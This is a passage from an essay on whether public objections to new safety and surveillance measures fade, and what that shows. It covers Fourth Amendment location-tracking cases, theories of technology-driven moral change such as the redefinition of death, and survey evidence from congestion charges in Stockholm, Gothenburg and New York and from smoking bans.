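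GPS trackers let police follow a car without officers nearby. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had used one to track a suspect's car for four weeks. The Court ruled against the police because they had trespassed on the car to attach the tracker, but five justices also thought that such long tracking invaded privacy. Justice Alito reasoned that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people didn't expect police to record every movement of their cars. His reasoning is very close to Surden's argument.

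In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to phone companies' records of which cell sites a phone has connected to. The majority stressed that police could use these records to trace the past movements of someone nobody had suspected at the time. Kerr published his theory before *Jones* and *Carpenter*, so they are a fairer test of it than the cases he built it on, and the reasoning in both fits it well.

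*Chatrie* began in 2019, when a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had logged each phone's position about every two minutes, accurate to about 20 metres. It gave police anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

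On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Google held it. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result because he considered the records Chatrie's property. But he asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer could lawfully have tailed Chatrie for as long.

That would be a good comparison if police had suspected Chatrie before the robbery. They hadn't, and no number of officers could have gone back afterwards and followed everyone who had been near the building. Justice Kagan makes much the same point in the majority opinion. With this data, police don't have to decide in advance whom or what to watch, because Google has in effect been watching everywhere.

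Alito dissented, although the majority relied on his reasoning in *Jones*. He thought two hours was too short to reveal much, and complained that police now need a warrant whenever new technology makes a person's location easy to obtain. In Kerr's terms, he argued that the change was too small to require an adjustment. If the Court is restoring an old balance, it is also doing so unevenly. Alito observed that police can still get bank records without a warrant under a 1976 decision, although card payments now give a similarly detailed picture of someone's life.

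The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie himself will gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a valid geofence warrant at all. Google moved these records onto users' devices in 2025 and says it can no longer search them, but many other apps still collect locations.

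Even if valid warrants are possible, requiring them restores only part of the old protection. Police already had warrants for those 11,000 requests to Google in 2020. Police apply for a warrant once, whereas a five-car team cost $275 for every hour it followed one person. To make location searches as rare as they used to be, lawmakers would have to add another limit, such as allowing them only for serious crimes.

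### Working out what the old rule was for

Kerr describes his theory as a form of what the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls translation. Lessig argued in *Fidelity in Translation* (1993) that judges who apply an old text word for word in a changed world may alter its effect, as a literal translator can alter the meaning of a sentence. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search because officers had not entered anyone's house. The rule had not changed, but it protected much less once people held private conversations by telephone. The Court changed its approach in 1967.

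Translating an old rule to new technology is harder when the rule protected several things at once. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig imagines a program that spreads from computer to computer looking for one illegally held government document. It reports back only if it finds the document, and innocent users never notice it. An eighteenth-century search of every house would have disturbed the occupants, insulted their dignity and given officials enormous power. The rule against such searches prevented all three harms, so nobody had to say which mattered most. The program disturbs nobody, but it still gives officials a great deal of power. Lessig calls this a latent ambiguity and thinks we have to resolve it by making a choice, because the people who wrote the rule never made one.

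Many objections to safety measures have the same ambiguity. A driver who dislikes roadside searches may mind the delay, the implied accusation or the officer's power over her. A camera that reads number plates removes the delay and, if it scans every car, most of the accusation. She can't use her dislike of searches to judge the camera until she works out which of these she minded.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that every social setting has norms about what information belongs there and who may pass it to whom. When a patient tells her doctor about an illness, for example, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. A new practice that breaks such norms violates what Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. A practice can do this even if each piece of information was already visible to somebody, so the fact that streets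 are public is not enough to justify a camera network.

Nissenbaum favours settled norms by default, but she accepts a new practice if it serves the purposes of the setting and wider values, such as freedom and fairness, better than the old norm did. For example, an electronic toll company might record where cars go so that it can bill their owners. Giving a driver's record to her husband's divorce lawyer would break the norm and do nothing for road travel. If she went missing in a snowstorm, giving the record to rescuers would also break the norm, but hardly anyone would object.

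Nissenbaum's presumption is easier to defend than a rule that always restores the old level. It lets an objection count before the objector can explain it, and it lets supporters of the new practice overcome that objection by showing that the practice works better. However, people will disagree about the purpose of a setting. Officials may say that a road is for safe travel, while drivers may also value being able to go somewhere without explaining why.

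### Why restore the old balance?

The main objection to equilibrium-adjustment is that the old balance may have been wrong. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin argues in *Privacy at Risk* (2007) that the Supreme Court has often undervalued privacy in weighing it against security. If he is right, a judge who restores an earlier balance may repeat a mistake. Other critics could also object to the old balance on behalf of crime victims, since police in 1950 failed to solve many crimes they could solve now.

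Kerr lets judges return to a past level of surveillance without explaining why that level was right, which Bostrom and Ord's reversal test would require. Suppose we ask someone who opposes cheap phone tracking whether police in 1950 should have been even less able to follow people. If she says no, she implies that police wages and petrol prices in 1950 happened to produce the right amount of surveillance, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

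Kerr concedes that Year Zero may have given the police too much power or too little, and he doesn't claim that its balance is "inherently correct". He argues that judges have good reasons to restore it anyway. They are interpreting a constitution, so it isn't their job to choose whatever balance they think best. They also know very little about how a new rule will work in practice, because they see only a small share of cases and otherwise rely on newspapers and television like everyone else. Experience with the old rules gives them at least a known starting point.

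Kerr also thinks a shared aim helps judges with different philosophies produce consistent law. He imagines a court of nine justices who have no shared aim. Three always follow the closest precedent, two always choose the most protective rule for new technology, two always choose the least protective, and two weigh each case afresh. By his count, this court would require warrants for car searches by five votes to four, and would let police use GPS trackers and thermal imagers freely in public places by seven to two. These rulings would add to the shifts in police power that technology had already caused, since cars had weakened the police and the surveillance tools had strengthened them.

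This is a good reply on behalf of judges, although the five separate opinions in *Chatrie* suggest that judges can share an aim and still disagree about a lot. It is much weaker for legislators and voters, who are free to choose a better balance and can ask for evidence first. Only the argument from ignorance applies well to them too. If we don't know what cheap tracking will do to a society, we have some reason to stay near conditions we have experienced, at least until we learn more. Bostrom and Ord would accept this as an argument from risk, but they would also want to count the risks of leaving crimes unsolved.

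Slobogin thinks courts should require stronger justification for more intrusive methods, whatever the past balance was. In 1993, he and the psychologist Joseph Schumacher surveyed people about how intrusive different methods seem, and they argued that some Supreme Court decisions don't match what people regard as private. His approach avoids treating 1950 or 1791 as a standard. But people may rate a method as intrusive because it is unfamiliar, so their answers can still favor the status quo.

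Timing is a problem for both approaches. Kerr advises the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because judges who act early are likely to misjudge its effects. In *Chatrie*, the Court ruled seven years after the robbery and nearly a year after Google had made the method obsolete. A long wait also gives people time to get used to being tracked, which can weaken the expectations a court might want to protect.

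### When reviewing records becomes cheap

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, takes this last point much further. It argues that people's sense of what is reasonable depends on their experience, which depended on the options that they and others had, so expectations will change when the options do. On this view, an expectation of privacy reflects what used to be difficult, and we shouldn't assume that it can or should survive once the difficulty has gone.

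Cameras and phones already record a great deal, but until recently, reviewing the recordings required paid staff. The essayist expects AI to remove much of this cost. If a language model can review phone records at a small fraction of the cost, police might sensibly examine a hundred times as many. Software can also follow whole crowds from camera to camera and infer things people never disclosed. In a 2018 study the essay cites, a neural network shown photographs from a dating site could tell gay people from straight people about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for human judges.

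The essayist sees three ways to react when hidden facts become easy to discover. People can accept them, as many Americans have come to accept having gay neighbours. They can use the knowledge to exclude people, which the essayist would welcome if it kept violent passengers off the subway but would fear if it targeted critics of a government. Or they can agree to act as if they don't know, as anti-discrimination law requires of employers who can easily tell an applicant's race. Lawmakers who restore an old privacy protection are often choosing the third reaction. The essayist doubts this can last, because fear of terrorism and war will lead governments to adopt mass surveillance, which will then be put to other uses.

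The essay therefore proposes changing the rules that surveillance would enforce. Immigration law, for example, should be law that cities are willing to help enforce. People with access to surveillance systems should themselves be watched, to expose corrupt uses. Societies should become more tolerant of harmless deviance and bring the criminal law into line with how people behave. If most drivers safely exceed a speed limit by 20 miles an hour, automatic tracking would punish nearly everyone, so the limit should change first. Individuals might also start to behave as if somebody is watching.

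The proposal to raise speed limits is itself an equilibrium-adjustment, because it would restore the leeway that weak enforcement used to give drivers. Legislators could also reconsider whether that leeway was a good idea, since some of those drivers were not driving safely.

A commenter on the essay raised two serious objections. The first is that laws and opinions will keep changing, so something a person says openly today may be unacceptable in fifteen years, when the record will still exist. Making today's laws more tolerant would not protect that person. The second is that people act differently in different settings, and a remark can ruin someone when it leaks from one setting into another. Nissenbaum's norms are meant to prevent this harm, and the essay's proposals do little about it.

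The other objection is that the essayist trusts government too much. Efficient surveillance would be fairly safe with good immigration rules and honest watchmen, but a later government could change the rules while keeping the cameras. One commenter wanted to keep "some sand in the gears of government" to limit how fast things can go wrong. By this argument, the expense of surveillance was useful because it slowed down bad governments as well as good ones, even if nobody can say how much surveillance is ideal.

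A commenter in the thread argued that slow government is becoming more dangerous than fast government, since new technologies such as engineered organisms could threaten human survival before officials respond. The commenter gave the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines as an example of useful speed. Another commenter answered that a fast government is no more likely to make the right decision. Both may be right, but a government doesn't have to do everything at the same speed. It can approve vaccines in weeks and still require police to get a magistrate's approval before they search records of a million people's movements.

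## The view that morals and technology change together

Theorists of technomoral change, many of them at Dutch universities, think that neither people's expectations before a change nor their opinions after it provide a fixed standard for judging the other. A court relies on the earlier expectations when it restores an old level of privacy, and a campaigner relies on the later opinions when telling objectors that they will soon get over it. Many of these theorists follow the American pragmatist John Dewey, who thought that people find out what they value by trying a change, living with it and examining the results.

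### What is wrong with "cultural lag"

The sociologist William Ogburn offered a simpler picture in 1922. He argued that inventions change material life first and that laws, customs and beliefs take time to catch up, a delay he called cultural lag. His main test case was a safety measure, compensation for injured workers. Machines injured large numbers of American factory workers in the late nineteenth century, but most states did not guarantee compensation until the 1910s. Allport's *Social Change* (1924), a review of Ogburn's book, gives another example. When industry replaced farming, families suffered until governments introduced compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws.

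These examples are persuasive because hardly anyone now doubts that the laws were improvements. But we can call a moral view late only if we already know what it should change to. Someone who objects to number-plate cameras may be slow to adjust or may be right not to, and we can't tell which from how long the objection lasts.

Ogburn's theory also holds that technology changes first and morals respond. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes hard determinism, the idea that technology governs social life, from soft determinism, which allows that people may still decide some of the outcomes, but technology comes first in both. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, reply that technology is never the only cause of moral change, and that morals and technology influence each other. One of their cases is duelling in Britain. Many people argued that duels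 were wrong while gentlemen were still fighting them, so moral opinion changed before the practice did. Duelling lost its prestige partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up, and Hopster and his co-authors suggest that the pistol helped it spread, presumably because shooting takes less training than fencing.

With the seat belt interlock, it was the technology that had to adjust. Drivers complained until Congress got rid of it.

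### Values as hypotheses

Dewey distinguished a person's immediate reaction to a situation from the judgement she reaches after examining it. The fact that people desire something, he wrote, "only raises the question of its desirability; it does not settle it". The same is true of dislike. The account that van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, build on Dewey's work goes roughly like this:

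1. Something about a situation feels wrong, though nobody can yet say what the problem is.
2. People use values they have learned from earlier experience, such as privacy or fairness, to identify the problem.
3. They try a solution. If it doesn't work, they try another, and they may have to reinterpret the values too.
4. If a new interpretation proves useful in other situations, people come to share it and bring it to the next problem.

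On this view, an objection to a new safety measure is a reason to start an inquiry, even if the objector can't explain it yet.

Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection that Google introduced in 2013. Google understood privacy as control over one's own data, and promised this control to the people who wore the glasses. But people near a wearer couldn't tell whether he was filming them, and Google's promise didn't protect them in places like a gym changing room. They felt uncomfortable before they could explain why, and later began to describe privacy in other ways, for example as the ordinary courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers.

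A reinterpretation can also spread beyond one device. Once search engines made old information easy to find, people could lose jobs over a photograph or a conviction from years before. In 2014 Europeans gained a "right to be forgotten", which lets them have some of this material removed. Van de Poel and Kudina treat this as a value adapting to new conditions, but they acknowledge that a British law of 1974 already let people put some old convictions behind them. The value may have changed less than the effort needed to protect it. People needed little help from the law to have their pasts forgotten when old newspapers sat in archives, which is a good example of Surden's latent structural constraints.

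### Six ways technology changes morals

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology can change moral beliefs and practices:

1. It changes people's options. An alcohol interlock, for instance, removes the option of driving that car while drunk.
2. It changes the costs of a choice. Reliable contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex outside marriage lost much of its stigma.
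3. It makes new relationships possible. People can befriend strangers on other continents, and then have to work out what they owe them.
4. It changes what people expect of each other. Once employees carried smartphones, many employers expected quick replies in the evening.
5. It shifts the balance of power. When American car buyers could compare prices online, salespeople began to treat them more honestly.
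6. It changes how people see a situation. Ultrasound images let parents see a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient.

Danaher and Sætra say that they are describing changes in what people believe and do, and that moral truth may never change. Their list can therefore help explain why an objector or her grandchildren changed their minds, but it can't show whether she was mistaken. The second mechanism is especially important here because it can change the reasons for a moral rule. Avoiding unwanted pregnancy was one reason for the taboo on sex outside marriage, and contraception greatly weakened that reason. Someone who accepted the taboo in 1900 and someone who rejected it in 1980 could both have been responding sensibly to the facts of their time. A later change of opinion therefore doesn't always mean the earlier opinion was wrong.

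New options can also take away excuses. Before mobile phones, nobody had to explain why she couldn't be reached on a walk. Similarly, carmakers didn't have to justify selling cars that drunk people could start until someone invented a device that could stop them. After that, leaving the device out became a choice carmakers might have to defend.

The effects of these mechanisms are hard to predict. Washing machines may have freed women to work outside the home, or they may have raised standards of cleanliness so much that women did more laundry than before. Danaher and Sætra report both accounts without choosing between them.

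### How doctors redefined death

Until the 1950s, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity nearly always stopped within minutes of each other, so nobody had to decide which separated the living from the dead. Then hospitals began using mechanical ventilators, which could keep patients' hearts beating by pumping air into their lungs. Some of these patients showed no electrical activity in the brain.

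Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, describe how confused people were in the 1950s about what to do with comatose patients. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said doctors had "no language to describe" the ones he saw in 1955. In 1957 Pope Pius XII told a conference of anaesthetists that it was up to doctors to define death. One American newspaper concluded that doctors could do everything possible to keep comatose patients alive, and another that they could withdraw treatment.

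Transplantation made the question more urgent. Surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first human heart transplant in 1967. A patient on a ventilator could be an excellent donor because the heartbeat kept the organs in good condition, but taking the heart from a living patient would be killing. At a symposium in 1966, doctors and other experts could not agree on whether to redefine death. Some warned against doing so merely to make transplantation easier. Two years later, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for diagnosing death by the permanent loss of brain function, which soon became authoritative.

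Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, argue that Danaher and Sætra's list omits the role of concepts in cases like this one. The ventilator created a new physical state, but doctors had to decide how to classify it. By calling it "brain death", they made it permissible to disconnect the patient or remove organs. Under the old definition, the same acts might have counted as homicide. Concepts can therefore hinder moral change as well as advance it.

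The dead donor rule forbids surgeons from causing a donor's death by removing organs. Nickel and colleagues cite the view that this rule stayed the same while the definition of death changed, but Hopster and colleagues count it among the new norms that came with the concept of brain death. Both descriptions may be fair, since it was already wrong to kill one patient for another's benefit, but surgeons had little need for a rule about donors before they could transplant organs.

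Brain death is still disputed. Critics say that the Harvard committee gave too much weight to the supply of organs and too little to the question of what death is. In the United States, a model law of 1981 requires the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but the brains of some patients who meet the usual tests still regulate hormones. In 2013, doctors in California declared a teenager, Jahi McMath, brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows religious objections to that diagnosis, and her heart kept beating until 2018. Some bioethicists would now abandon the dead donor rule and ask instead whether the donor consented and can no longer be harmed.

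The 1966 warning was partly right. Some of the committee's members did want criteria that would not delay transplants. That doesn't make the criteria wrong, because doctors would have had to decide how to treat these patients even if nobody needed their organs. Another objection, that a warm body with a beating heart is obviously alive, depends on a sign that had always been reliable. With a ventilator, the heart could keep beating without the things that used to accompany it. Neither the old intuition nor the technology shows which of those things mattered.

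### "You'll get used to it"

The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra thinks that people follow most moral rules out of habit and notice them only when something, often a new technology, disturbs the habit. Nickel and colleagues object that habits can change quietly, and that a technology can cause alarm before anyone has used it. They put more weight on moral uncertainty, which affects some groups more than others. When home pregnancy tests were new, many women welcomed the privacy, but one practitioner wrote to a medical journal in 1976 asking for legislation to limit "such potentially dangerous kits". The early kits were complicated, so doctors had some reason to worry about mistakes. But doctors were also about to lose their role in telling women whether they were pregnant. When a profession objects to a new device, it helps to consider its members' interests as well as their expertise.

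Swierstra and his co-authors have also catalogued the arguments that recur when new technologies appear. Promoters usually begin with promised benefits. Critics can doubt that the benefits will arrive, say that the drawbacks are greater, or deny that the benefits are good, as some deaf people did when surgeons offered them cochlear implants. If neither side wins, the two sides often move on to arguing about rights, fairness, or what makes a good life.

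Promoters and critics of an invention also argue about how new it is. Promoters first call it revolutionary to attract money and attention. When critics reply that a revolutionary invention must have unknown risks, the promoters say it is nothing new. For example, a company might tell police that number-plate cameras will transform their work, then tell the public that the cameras only do what a constable with a notebook has always done. Critics can also use the comparison to argue that if the new practice is objectionable, perhaps we should reconsider the old one too.

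When these arguments fail to settle a debate, promoters may turn to the habituation argument. People were once frightened of trains and shocked by contraceptives, and some saw the first IVF baby as a monster. The argument is that people got used to all of these and will get used to the new technology too. Critics answer that getting used to it is the harm. A harmless first use may make people tolerate a worse one later, or a device justified in one place may spread to places where it isn't. A critic of alcohol interlocks might accept them for convicted drunk drivers but fear that they will get everyone used to cars that test their drivers. Danaher and Sætra mention a subtler effect, that people need less trust in each other as monitoring gets closer to perfect. A society could lose much of that trust without anyone noticing.

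Both sides predict that people will stop objecting, so if people do stop, that alone can't show which side was right. We have to ask why they stopped. They may have learned that the measure works and that the harms they feared didn't occur, or they may have forgotten what they used to have. The critic's forecast of worse uses can also be tested if she says what she expects and roughly when.

Sometimes people only seem to have got used to something. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) describes pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because each believes the others approve of it. In several countries, for example, female genital cutting is much more common than support for it. So if critics of a safety measure fall silent, we can't assume they agree with it.

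This debate exposes a weakness in the pragmatist position. If inquiry begins with a feeling that something is wrong and succeeds when the feeling goes away, it could succeed because people have become numb to the problem. Van de Poel and Kudina make this worse by allowing values to change during the inquiry they guide, since people may then judge a measure by values that the measure produced. Van de Poel recognizes that a change in values can be progress, regress or neither, and that we may be unable to tell which. He suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which we can be justified in changing because of new information or experience. This is a better test than whether people have stopped feeling uneasy. Under it, acceptance that comes from boredom or fear of speaking out counts for little, while acceptance by people who have lived with the measure and know what it does,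 including those it burdens, counts for more. We still have to decide which experiences count, and people who disagree about the measure may disagree about that too.

### Trials and Collingridge's dilemma

If people learn what they value by living with a change, governments should introduce safety measures in ways that they can revise as people learn. They can run a trial before deciding, as Stockholm did with its congestion charge in 2006, or add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Van de Poel also recommends monitoring the effects of new technology and designing it so that people can adjust it later.

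Another advantage of a sunset clause is that omission bias works against the new measure as well as for it, because legislators have to act to keep the law. But they may renew it without much thought. Congress put expiry dates on sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001 and made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. A review can also consider whether moral views have changed. The Dutch Embryo Act prohibited creating embryos for research but required a reassessment after five years, partly for this purpose. Someone who thinks the harm lies in people getting used to such research could fairly object that the review would treat that harm as a reason to lift the ban.

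The main difficulty with all this advice is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, drivers noticed the convenience of cars at once, but the damage to the climate became clear only after people had built cities around driving.

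Some safety measures largely escape the dilemma. A government can end random breath tests by sending the officers home. A device in every new car is much harder to undo, because older cars may stay on the road for twenty years. So is a database of everyone's movements, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. The case for a trial is therefore strongest for measures that are hard to reverse, but these are also the hardest to try on a small scale. Limited releases can help. Relatively few people ever wore Google Glass, but the people around them still discovered a problem that Google's idea of privacy didn't cover.

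Moral change makes Collingridge's dilemma harder. A trial long enough to reveal the slow harms that concerned Burke may also be long enough for people to stop minding them. A government can reduce this problem by asking objectors before the trial what they expect to go wrong and publishing their answers along with the results that would lead it to stop. People's values may still shift during the trial, but they will have a record of what they cared about at the start.

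## Does later acceptance show that the objection was wrong?

Promoters and critics of a new measure often agree that people will get used to it. Surveys from before and after a change can show whether opposition really fades, and sometimes why. The most detailed surveys are about charges for driving in a city. Cities introduce these charges mainly to reduce congestion or raise money, rather than to improve safety. They are still a useful comparison, because they burden drivers and meet fierce objections, and researchers have tried to measure each possible cause of the change in opinion separately.

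### Stockholm before and after the charge

In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers between €1 and €2 each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised there would be no charge, but the small Green party had demanded the trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30 to 50%. The city stopped charging before a referendum in September 2006, in which 53% voted for the charge, and resumed in 2007.

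*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on Stockholm's congestion charge. The figures exclude people who didn't know how they would vote.

| Survey | State of the charge | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Trial under way | 53% |
| December 2007 | Back in force | 65% |
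| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

Support doubled from its low point in 2005, a rise of 34 points, but part of that was a recovery. Measured from 2004, the rise is 25 points. Some surveys covered the whole county and others only the city, but this makes little difference because support in the city was only about three points higher.

Eliasson finds little evidence for most commentators' assumption that people changed their minds because they saw the charge work. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose somewhat in 2006, stayed level in 2007 and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support for the charge stayed high. Support also rose among people whose beliefs about the effects stayed the same throughout. Among those who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest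 doesn't explain the change either, since support rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who often paid and also rose among people without a car.

Many people seem not to have noticed their own part in the change. Drivers' answers implied that they had cut their trips across the ring by 5 to 10%, but private trips had fallen by about 30%. They also forgot their earlier opinions. In 2006, 29% of respondents said that they had become more positive about the charge that year. In a survey a year later, only 13% said that they had become more positive in 2006, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points.

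Press coverage and party positions in Stockholm also changed during this period. Before the trial, 39% of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and 3% were positive. Once it started, 22% were negative and 42% positive. The parties that had opposed the charge came to support it after the region negotiated a large package of transport projects, partly paid for by the revenue. Eliasson suggests that people had no settled opinion about using prices to ration road space, so they relied on their opinions about a more familiar issue. Someone who saw the charge as a tax in 2005 might have seen it as an environmental policy by 2007.

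### What changed in Gothenburg

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013, mainly to help pay for new roads and railways. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) reports on questionnaires sent to random samples of adults two months before the charge started and again a year later. The first round drew about 1,600 usable replies and the second about 1,400, from different people. Among those with an opinion, the share who would vote for the charge and the road and rail projects together rose from 33% to 50%.

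The questionnaires also asked what effects people expected or had noticed, how much they paid, and what they thought about taxes, the environment and pricing in general. The researchers used these answers to build a statistical model of how people would vote, which let them estimate how much of the rise in support came from changes in the answers.

Benefits that exceeded expectations explained none of the rise in support, because belief in the benefits fell. Belief in the drawbacks fell too, which could account for at most 9% of the rise. Improvements to public transport accounted for 2%, and changes in related attitudes, such as those towards taxes, for about 11%. Loss aversion in the strict sense didn't seem to matter. If it had, people who paid a lot should have changed their minds more than people who paid little, but support rose by similar amounts in almost every group. The researchers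 attributed the rest, more than two-thirds of the rise, to status quo bias.

That last figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers attributed to status quo bias whatever their other questions left unexplained. The laboratory experiments measured the bias directly by varying which option was the existing one. The unexplained remainder here could include relief that the payment system worked, or a change of tone in the local press. Still, a general preference for existing arrangements would produce a similar rise in every group, and few of the other explanations would.

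The effect was also limited. Two-thirds of a 17-point rise is about 11 points, and half of the people with an opinion still opposed the charge after nearly a year. In Gothenburg's September 2014 referendum, 55% voted to abolish the charge, according to *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017). *The Gothenburg Congestion charges*, a study of the scheme's costs and benefits, gives the figure as 57%. The charge stayed because the vote was only advisory and all the traditional parties backed the scheme.

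A poll in March 2016 then found less support for the charge, which the city had raised in 2015 to help pay for the projects. The largest project was a rail tunnel whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost, and newspapers had begun to question whether it was worth building. People who turned against the charge at this point may have been responding to a good argument.

### Other cities

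Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, compared Stockholm and Gothenburg with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge at the time of the surveys. People's views on taxes, equality, the environment and pricing were related to their votes in much the same way in all four cities, but people who already lived with a charge were more likely to support one. Hess and Börjesson conclude that the main cause is "status quo acceptance", a tendency to support the current situation. The comparison is rough because each questionnaire described a different scheme. Lyon's scheme, for example, was hypothetical and would have operated day and night.

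The same tendency may explain why people who support an existing charge can oppose extending it. In 2013, more than 70% of people in the city of Stockholm supported the charge they had, but only 47% wanted to extend it to a motorway that was still free. In Oslo, about 70% of people opposed a toll ring before it opened in 1990. Opposition fell to 52% by 1998, then rose to 64% in 2001 amid a debate about a higher toll and new projects. As of 2014, supporters had never outnumbered opponents. Some of these people may have disliked each change because it was a change, but others may have thought the existing toll was high enough.

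New York has charged most drivers $9 a day to enter the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025, and pollsters disagree about how far opinion moved. In December 2024, Siena College found that 32% of city voters supported the toll, according to the Partnership for New York City (2025), a business group that backs it. In March, Siena found that 42% wanted to keep the toll and 35% wanted it removed, according to Mass Transit's *NY* (2025). But Siena had first asked about the governor's decision to start the toll and later about keeping it. Quinnipiac University (2025) asked city voters in March whether they supported the toll, and they opposed it by 54% to 41%. Quinnipiac had found almost the same result, 52% to 42%, when the toll was only an idea, according to Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers’ Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018).

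In the same March poll, city voters disapproved, by 49% to 45%, of President Trump's attempt to end the toll. That means more people objected to ending it than supported having it. Some were presumably judging Trump, but we would also expect this result if people prefer whichever arrangement is in place. Statewide opinion, however, moved slightly towards ending the toll in the spring. Siena College (2025) found that voters favoured eliminating it by 41% to 39% in May and by 44% to 37% in its next poll.

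Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed the same New Yorkers in the months before and after the toll began, which avoids most of these problems. Support rose only from 38% to 41%. Respondents also learned more about the toll, which seems to explain at least part of the increase. In January 2026, WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* reported that the political uproar had largely faded. That is weaker evidence than a poll, because people can stop arguing about a toll they still dislike.

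### Smoking bans and speed limits

Ireland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and other workplaces in March 2004, chiefly to protect workers from other people's smoke. Fong and colleagues (2006), in *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places*, interviewed 769 Irish smokers by telephone before the ban and again eight or nine months after it began. The share who supported a complete ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. Support rose less among smokers interviewed in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet.

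These smokers bore the burden of the ban, so their change of mind counts for more than approval from people who had never smoked. They also had a chance to learn from experience, since 98% had seen people smoking on their last pub visit before the ban and only 5% had afterwards. Goodman and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the Irish Smoking Ban on Respiratory Health of Bar Workers and Air Quality in Dublin Pubs*, measured the air in 42 pubs and found 83% less fine particle pollution after the ban. But Fong and colleagues did not separate the causes of the smokers' change of mind, as the Gothenburg researchers did. A smoker who found going outside a small nuisance would have given the same answer as one who simply accepted the new rule.

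Acceptance doesn't always follow. In a 2020 survey for the Welsh Government, about 80% of adults said they would support a 20 mph speed limit where they lived. In September 2023 Wales lowered the standard limit on built-up roads from 30 to 20 mph. Nearly 470,000 people signed a petition against the change, in a country of about three million, and later polls found a majority opposed. The government then let councils restore the old limit on some roads, although casualties on the affected roads had fallen by roughly a quarter in the first year.

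The 2020 question was about people's own streets, where they would enjoy the quiet and safety, but the law also covered streets they only drove through. So people may have come to dislike the limit because they learned its drawbacks from experience. But as with random breath tests, drivers don't see the crashes the limit prevents, so they may have learned more about its drawbacks than its benefits.

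### The first days after a change

After several months of living with a measure, people have had time both to learn about it and to get used to it, so it is hard to tell which changed their attitudes. The psychologist Kristin Laurin reduced this problem by comparing attitudes just before and just after a change took effect. Her paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of rationalization, which means seeing a situation more favourably because it has become the one we live in.

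The first study found that San Francisco residents viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles on city property more favourably just after it took effect than just before. The second looked at Ontario's ban on smoking on restaurant patios and in some other outdoor places. Shortly before the ban took effect, smokers estimated that they did about 15% of their smoking in those places. Shortly afterwards, they recalled having done only about 8% there. The third study found that Americans thought better of Donald Trump just after his 2017 inauguration than just before, even if they thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

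San Franciscans can't have learned much about the effects of a bottle ban in so short a time. The Ontario result also suggests one way rationalization works. If a smoker remembers hardly ever smoking on patios, the ban will seem to have taken little from her. Stockholm residents who forgot their earlier opposition may have done something similar.

Laurin's results are good evidence that rationalization happens, but they don't show how long it lasts or how much of a change in attitudes over several years it explains. Only the smoking ban was a safety measure in the ordinary sense, and that study measured memories rather than approval of the ban. People may also rationalize a change before it comes. Eliasson cites research by Schade and Baum, who found that people think better of a road charge if they believe it is inevitable. Yet support in Stockholm fell as the trial approached, perhaps because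 the promised referendum gave opponents hope of winning.

### What the change of opinion proves

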